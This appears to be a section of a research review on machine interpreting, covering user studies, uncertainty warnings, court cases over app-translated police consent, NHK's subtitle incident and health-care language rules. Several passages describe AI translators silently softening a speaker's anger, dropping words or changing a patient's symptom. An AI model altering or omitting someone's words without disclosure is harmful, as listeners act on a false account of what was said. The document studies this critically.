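All three experiments used written text and gave people time to think. In consecutive interpreting, the fleet manager could glance at a back-translation before the mechanic heard anything. In simultaneous interpreting, the back-translation would reach her after the mechanic had heard the mistake, while she was saying her next sentence.

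### Helping the listener

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested aids for people who receive translated speech. Forty-five people who knew varying amounts of French played a game of 16 rounds. In each round, a player could listen to a short French passage and read Whisper's English translation of every sentence. The player chose which sentences to send to a "professional" for a correct translation. A language model then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage.

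A right answer earned up to 12 points, but each correction reduced the reward, and correcting every sentence reduced it to zero. A wrong answer lost players 6 points. To score well, players had to learn which errors the system tended to make and correct only those that mattered. One group had no aid, one saw a transcript of the French, and one saw likely errors highlighted in the English.

| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Final score | Final score, players with basic French |
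|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 34.0 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 | 41.8 |

With highlights, players gave the most right answers but scored lowest, because they often corrected whatever the software had marked, and each correction lowered their score. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance, but whether that label fits depends on the penalty for a correction. The game penalized unnecessary corrections heavily, while in a hospital, checking too many sentences may be much better than missing an error.

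Transcripts seemed to help players understand why the translation went wrong, for example when Whisper had transcribed a word incorrectly. Players with intermediate French benefited, averaging 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without. Fluent speakers did worse with transcripts, possibly because they read instead of listening. Players with basic French, who most resemble people who need an interpreter, also did slightly worse.

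Each aid had only 15 players, four or five of whom had basic French, so the last column is weak evidence. The highlights were also better than a live product could offer, because the software that made them had a correct English version of each passage, which nobody has during a real conversation.

### Other ways to act on doubt

A system can also ask the speaker to repeat something. This should work well if a truck drowned out one word. Repetition won't help if the system heard "march" correctly but chose the wrong meaning, because the speaker will say "march" again. Asking her to choose between "progress" and "the month" would be more useful.

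Fantinuoli argues that a machine interpreter should weigh the risk of an error against the delay, then go ahead, hedge, leave something out or ask. As an example, he suggests instructing the system to paraphrase cautiously and add a short hedge such as "approximately", or to omit the doubtful words, when recognition confidence is below 0.75 or estimated translation quality is below 0.6. He notes that these thresholds would need testing in each setting.

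Adding a hedge to a speaker's words is a bad idea unless the listener can tell whose doubt it is. If the manager says that she paid 412 euros and the mechanic hears "approximately 412 euros", he will think that she doesn't remember the price. Omitting the amount is no better. Both change what she said without his knowledge, even though they are meant as safety measures. A separate message, such as "Interpreter: the amount was unclear", avoids this but takes a few seconds.

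When the uncertainty is between two meanings, the system could show both. Carpuat and colleagues report that some people already compare several translation tools to understand a difficult text, and that studies have found benefits from seeing more than one output. This works better on a screen than in audio, because a listener would have to remember both versions while the speaker keeps talking.

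The mediator can keep the original visible without interrupting the conversation. Carpuat and colleagues recommend this because many people use translation to help with a language they partly know. For someone who doesn't know the language at all, the original is still a record that a bilingual colleague can check later.

Calling a human interpreter is the only one of these responses that brings in someone who understands both sides. It is slow and expensive, so it makes most sense when an error would be serious and nobody in the conversation can resolve the doubt. The experiments above don't show how a mid-call handover would work. The interpreter would have missed everything said before joining, and would have to rely on the machine's transcript or ask people to start again.

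### Signalling by stakes

One reason to signal uncertainty is consent. The manager may be happy to let software translate a question about opening hours but want an interpreter when discussing a contract. She can't make that choice sensibly if every sentence sounds equally certain. Warnings also help people know when to start a repair. In the typed role-plays, people often let confusing parts of a message pass, and they had no reason to ask about parts that read well. Safety matters most in settings such as medicine, where Fantinuoli considers it a condition of responsible use to have ways to handle uncertainty.

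But warnings distract people and slow them down, and the experiments give little reason to expect much benefit from simple marks. Software that finds no errors can also give false comfort. When the highlighting software in the test by Ki and colleagues found nothing, people read "AI did not detect any errors", which was accurate but is easy to take to mean that there were none.

How much the absence of a warning should reassure anyone depends on the detector. In the starting case above, 2 of the 173 turns without a warning (1.2%) contain a serious error, compared with 5% of all turns, so the absence of a warning is useful evidence. With the detector that catches only half the errors, the figure is 2.6%. If a detector misses all omissions, the absence of a warning is no evidence that nothing was left out.

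A possible compromise is to warn people only when a mistake would matter. Suppose 40 of the 200 turns contain a price, a date, a "not" or a promise, and these turns include 6 of the 10 serious errors. If the same detector checks only those turns, it gives on average 4.8 correct warnings and 3.4 false alarms. People get about 8 warnings instead of 27, and 59% of them are correct, up from 30%.

That largely answers the complaint about distraction, but it makes false comfort worse, because 5.2 of the 10 errors now pass without a warning instead of 2. It also relies on the software to recognize important turns. If the recognizer drops a "not", it removes the word that would have marked the turn as important. The software could also miss a threat to take the vans elsewhere, because such a threat may contain no price, date or "not".

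At the end of the call, the system could show each person, in their own language, what the other side was told about prices, dates and promises. For these few important points, this seems better than depending on confidence scores. The manager would see a back-translation of what the mechanic received, and could correct a wrong date even if the software had given it a probability of 99%. This would take perhaps a minute, and warnings during the call could then be limited to words the system couldn't hear. The proposal needs testing with people in a hurry to hang up.

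### Can a system flag its own softening?

Softening is a different problem, because there may be no uncertainty to signal. Suppose the system turns "I'm sick of asking" into "I was wondering whether your team has had a chance to test the brakes". Polite requests are common in the text that models learn from, so each word may have a high probability. If the model softens the complaint every time, comparing ten translations won't reveal the change.

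If the translation ignores "sick", a small change to that word may hardly affect the translation's probability, and a method that measures sensitivity to the source word would then wrongly rate "sick" as safe. Quality estimation isn't a dependable alternative, since CometKiwi gave some of its highest scores to translations that failed on tone and social fit.

To detect softening, software would have to compare the tone of the original with that of the translation, instead of measuring uncertainty. One program could rate the anger in the manager's voice and words, and another could rate the anger in the translation. A large gap would trigger a message such as "The speaker sounds angrier than this translation". Researchers already measure lost hostility by comparing ratings before and after rewriting, so the necessary tools exist. But the ratings are unreliable for single sentences, and people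 express anger differently in different languages. The calculation about alerts applies here too, and a false alarm would give the mechanic the impression that a calm customer is furious.

Back-translation might work better, because the manager knows how angry she meant to sound. If she reads "I was wondering whether your team has had a chance to test the brakes", she can see that this isn't what she said. Back-translation would fail if the second translation added politeness, or if the tone depended on something her language doesn't mark, such as the choice between "du" and "Sie". Speakers in the back-translation experiments weren't asked to look for lost anger, so nobody knows how often they would notice it.

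Deliberate softening is much easier to disclose because the software doesn't have to estimate anything. If a company has set its product to replace swearing or tone down insults, the software can record each change as it happens and notify the listener.

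## Incidents and rules in hospitals, courts and broadcasting

A few machine translation errors are publicly documented in detail, usually because someone had a strong reason to compare the output with the original.

### "Can I search the car?"

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, a highway patrol trooper in Kansas stopped a driver named Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. The trooper spoke no Spanish, so he typed his questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes the encounter in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018). The case is old and concerns written translation, but the two men were using the tool to hold a live conversation.

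The trooper testified that he typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed from his eyes to the car. Google Translate translated the first question into Spanish as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car". Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah okay. Yeah, yeah. Go. Yes." The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

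The trooper could not check the Spanish, but he thought the answers suited his questions. The problem was discovered when the defense challenged the search and two professional interpreters studied the patrol car recording. One counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. Just before saying "yes", he had said no when the trooper asked whether he understood. The recording didn't show what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, so nobody could prove which question Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

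Prosecutors had to show that the defendant's consent to the search was clear and voluntary. They argued that the trooper had reasonably relied on Google Translate, since someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. The judge answered that an officer might reasonably use it to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when better options exist. A live translator had been available, though the trooper didn't know it. The judge barred prosecutors from using the drugs as evidence.

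A Texas court had reached the opposite result in 2017 with nearly the same Spanish phrase, but there the officer had also asked in English and the driver had opened the trunk. So the outcome depended on other evidence that the driver understood, as well as on the translation.

### A phone passed back and forth

The Pennsylvania case is closer to machine interpreting because both men spoke into an app. In December 2018 a state trooper stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, and the two handed the trooper's phone back and forth. If either paused mid-sentence, Google Translate stopped recording and began to translate.

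The appeal court's opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021) describes the patrol car's recording of the conversation. Carmenates gave long answers in Spanish, and the app left many of them out. It turned others into short pieces of nonsense, such as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper nevertheless testified that he had no trouble understanding the replies.

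The trooper then used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said "sí". The trooper pointed to a black duffel bag and gestured for Carmenates to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates later said that he took "see" literally and didn't think he could refuse.

The courts suppressed this evidence too, but the app was only part of the problem. The trooper himself used the word "see", which would have been just as vague in a perfect translation. He also kept Carmenates standing in the cold without a jacket and never told him he could refuse. In 2020 the appeal court found the consent valid, but it withdrew that decision, reheard the case with more judges and reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts. One reason was that the trooper had a Spanish consent form in his car the whole time.

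Courts don't always suppress evidence when they find a translation inadequate. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* describes an October 2021 federal ruling about a traffic stop the year before. The judge agreed that Google Translate was not good enough for obtaining consent, but refused to suppress the fentanyl the officer had found.

### A disputed name on Japanese television

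Japan controls a group of islands it calls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. On 10 February 2025, the English-language international channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. Online viewers could read live subtitles in nine other languages. According to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK produced these with a cascade that turned the sound into English subtitles and then translated them with Google's software.

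An NHK employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles referred to the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and stated that Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands, according to *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), a Japanese newspaper story in the AI Incident Database. NHK ended the subtitle service in all nine languages that day. Its president said that the translations were unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

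Diaoyu is the ordinary Chinese name for the islands, but a public broadcaster takes a side when it uses either name. A Chinese reader could have concluded that NHK had adopted China's name, which nobody at NHK had asked for, so this was hidden editorializing. A rater checking only whether the subtitles identified the right place might have missed it. The subtitles carried notices that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete (AI Incident Database, *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service*, 2025), but the notices didn't show which words to doubt.

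NHK then reviewed the previous week and found similar mistakes in the preceding four days. The service had been running since April 2020, so there may well have been earlier mistakes.

A human translator caused worse trouble over the same islands in August 2024. While reading the Chinese news on NHK radio, the translator, a contractor, left the script and said that the islands belonged to China. Four executives gave up part of their pay and another resigned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) published the government's official warning in September. This may help explain why an employee spotted the name in the subtitles six months later, and why NHK acted within hours.

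### Which errors become incidents

Case reports like these can establish that a failure happened and how it came to light, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many roadside conversations went through an app in those years or how many of them went well. Some failures probably went unreported. If the trooper in Kansas had found nothing in the car, Cruz-Zamora would have driven on, and no interpreter would have listened to the recording.

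Counting entries in an incident database doesn't solve this. The AI Incident Database has three news stories about the single NHK incident. One story's English headline says the wrong name appeared in the English subtitles, but its text says it appeared in the Chinese subtitles.

An error is more likely to become an incident if it produces something strange or offensive that many people can see, which omissions and softening rarely do. In the Pennsylvania stop, the app dropped much of what the driver said, and the trooper didn't notice anything wrong. The omissions are known only because a camera recorded the original Spanish and a criminal charge gave people a reason to listen to it.

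*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) gives an invented example of an AI interpreter softening a patient's words. The patient uses an idiom to describe tightness in the chest, and the AI translates it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure". The doctor assumes the symptom is harmless and delays further tests. If the patient later had a heart attack, the doctor's decision would look reasonable because the file would say the patient had reported discomfort. An investigator would have no reason to suspect the translation and couldn't check it without a recording.

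The fleet manager's complaint would leave even less evidence. The garage would lose a customer and might blame its prices. A low number of reported softening incidents is therefore weak evidence that softening is rare. The experiments that compare messages before and after rewriting are better evidence of how common it is.

### American rules for hospitals

In the United States, hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money must follow rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. A court struck down parts of the current version, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). The language rules remain in the government's online edition of its regulations and cover two services separately.

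A hospital must offer a qualified interpreter for conversation whenever the patient needs one, according to the July 2026 text of the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. The eCFR's *Definitions* describes a qualified interpreter as one who interprets without changes, omissions or additions and preserves the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of what the speaker said. Softening a speaker's words therefore breaks the rule, as does getting a dose wrong. The definition sets no acceptable error rate, and taken literally it would disqualify most of the professionals in the tests of machine interpreting.

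For text, a hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator has to review the result if any of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

It is uncertain how far this second rule applies to live speech. The regulation defines machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. That could describe a cascade with a microphone and a synthetic voice, but it fits an end-to-end model less well. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal analysis, concludes that the rules do not clearly include or exclude AI interpreting. Human review also seems impractical in a live conversation, because a person qualified to check each sentence before the patient hears it could interpret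 instead.

In a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that if an ambulance worker has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation until a qualified interpreter can take over. A qualified translator must then check the machine's output as soon as practicable. This check is possible only if the device keeps a record of both sides of the conversation, which the trooper's laptop in Kansas did not do.

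HHS also wrote that when a translated document doesn't require human review, patients should be warned that it may contain errors. The letter explains how HHS interprets the law and isn't binding. But the law itself covers even unintentional discrimination, as the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, points out.

A related part of the same rules covers deaf patients. It lists real-time captioning among the aids a hospital can provide, but does not specify whether a person must produce the captions or how accurate they must be. The requirements are much more exact for video links to human interpreters, which must not lag or show a blurry picture.

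### Courts, scribes and the EU

The Kansas ruling gives police a rough rule based on the stakes. They can use a translation app to ask someone's name, but not to get consent to a search. The ruling doesn't cover courtroom interpreting, where the codes for human interpreters are written on the assumption that a person is interpreting and can speak up when in doubt.

Courts are already receiving machine translations as evidence. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a case in which a British immigration tribunal considered how much weight to give a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. Anyone who doubts that translation can check it against the original letter. A court could check the interpretation of spoken testimony in the same way only if it recorded both the witness's own words and the interpretation.

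The American language rules don't mention AI scribes and are hard to apply to them. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, notes that a scribe built for conversations in one language can easily be used for multilingual ones, where the errors of each step accumulate. A scribe that drafts an English note from a visit partly in Spanish has translated as well as summarized, and a doctor who signs the note without knowing Spanish is not a qualified translator. On a plain reading, the rule on human review might apply to that note, but its wording seems meant for translated documents. Buyers can set their own standards, though the Ontario audit found that the province's purchasing agency had set no minimum for accuracy.

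The closest European Union rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio and text so that other software can detect it. Systems that don't substantially alter the meaning of the user's input are exempt from marking. This exemption might cover a faithful translation but not one that softens a complaint, so a company would need to know whether its product softens complaints to judge whether it is exempt.

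| Rule | Does it cover live speech? | Must anyone tell the user? | Is there an accuracy threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health care, interpreters | Yes | No duty specific to AI | No figure, but no changes, omissions or additions |
| US health care, machine translation | Unclear | No | No, human review instead |
| HHS letter (not binding) | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, for documents that need no human review | No |
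| Kansas ruling | Typed questions in a live police stop | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Probably, for synthetic voices and text | Yes, but not about particular errors | No |

The mechanic would not have learned from any of these that the manager was angrier than she sounded. Only the American health-care rules mention tone, in their standards for human interpreters and translators.

### What people would otherwise have had

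The best argument for AI mediators is that many people who need an interpreter don't get one. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters (Austin, 2026, *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*). A legal right doesn't always help. American law has required hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients for decades, yet in September HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department.

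Going without an interpreter can harm patients. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Chu and colleagues, which found that adult patients who didn't share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of returning to hospital than those who did. The difference was smaller where patients had access to verified interpreting.

Relatives are the usual substitute for an interpreter, and American rules discourage using them too. In an emergency, a hospital may rely on an untrained adult or a child until an interpreter arrives, much as HHS would allow with machine translation. Otherwise a child may not interpret, and an adult companion may do so only if the patient asks for it in private, with a qualified interpreter present. A patient who wants to talk about violence at home, for example, may not be able to speak freely if her husband is interpreting. An app, unlike her husband, has no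 stake in her answer, but Lopez Vera warns that it may send her words to an outside company's servers.

Nobody yet knows how the error rates of relatives and AI apps compare. Flores and colleagues found that untrained interpreters did worse than professionals, but the main tests of AI have compared it with professionals and students, not with relatives. A useful study would have relatives and an app interpret the same appointments, in Burmese as well as Spanish.

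Lopez Vera sets aside whether AI is better than nothing and objects to making it an accepted substitute for interpreters in routine care. Some invented numbers show how AI could be better than nothing and the objection could still hold. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 600 now get an interpreter and 400 get a relative or nobody. Suppose also that a serious misunderstanding occurs in 2% of visits with an interpreter, 5% with AI and 10% with a relative or nobody.

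| Arrangement | Misunderstandings among the 600 | Among the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| AI only where there was no interpreter | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| AI for everyone | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Using AI for everyone gives a slightly lower total than using no AI, so a hospital could truthfully report an improvement even though the 600 patients who used to have interpreters would be much worse off. If the AI's rate were 8% instead of 5%, using it only to fill gaps would still lower the total, to 44, but using it for everyone would raise the total to 80.

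Whether AI replaces human interpreters or supports them depends largely on budgets. The Irish Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, and *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the service is considering AI to cut that bill. Those savings would come from replacing people who already do this work. In California, by contrast, health organizations are testing live AI interpreting for routine administrative conversations to support human interpreters, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2026).

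AI translation should be compared with the alternatives people had at the time. The troopers in Kansas and Pennsylvania had a live translator and a printed Spanish form available, so they did not need to rely on the app. NHK's viewers had no such alternative. When the broadcaster shut the service down over a Chinese place name, people reading in Portuguese and Ukrainian also lost their subtitles.
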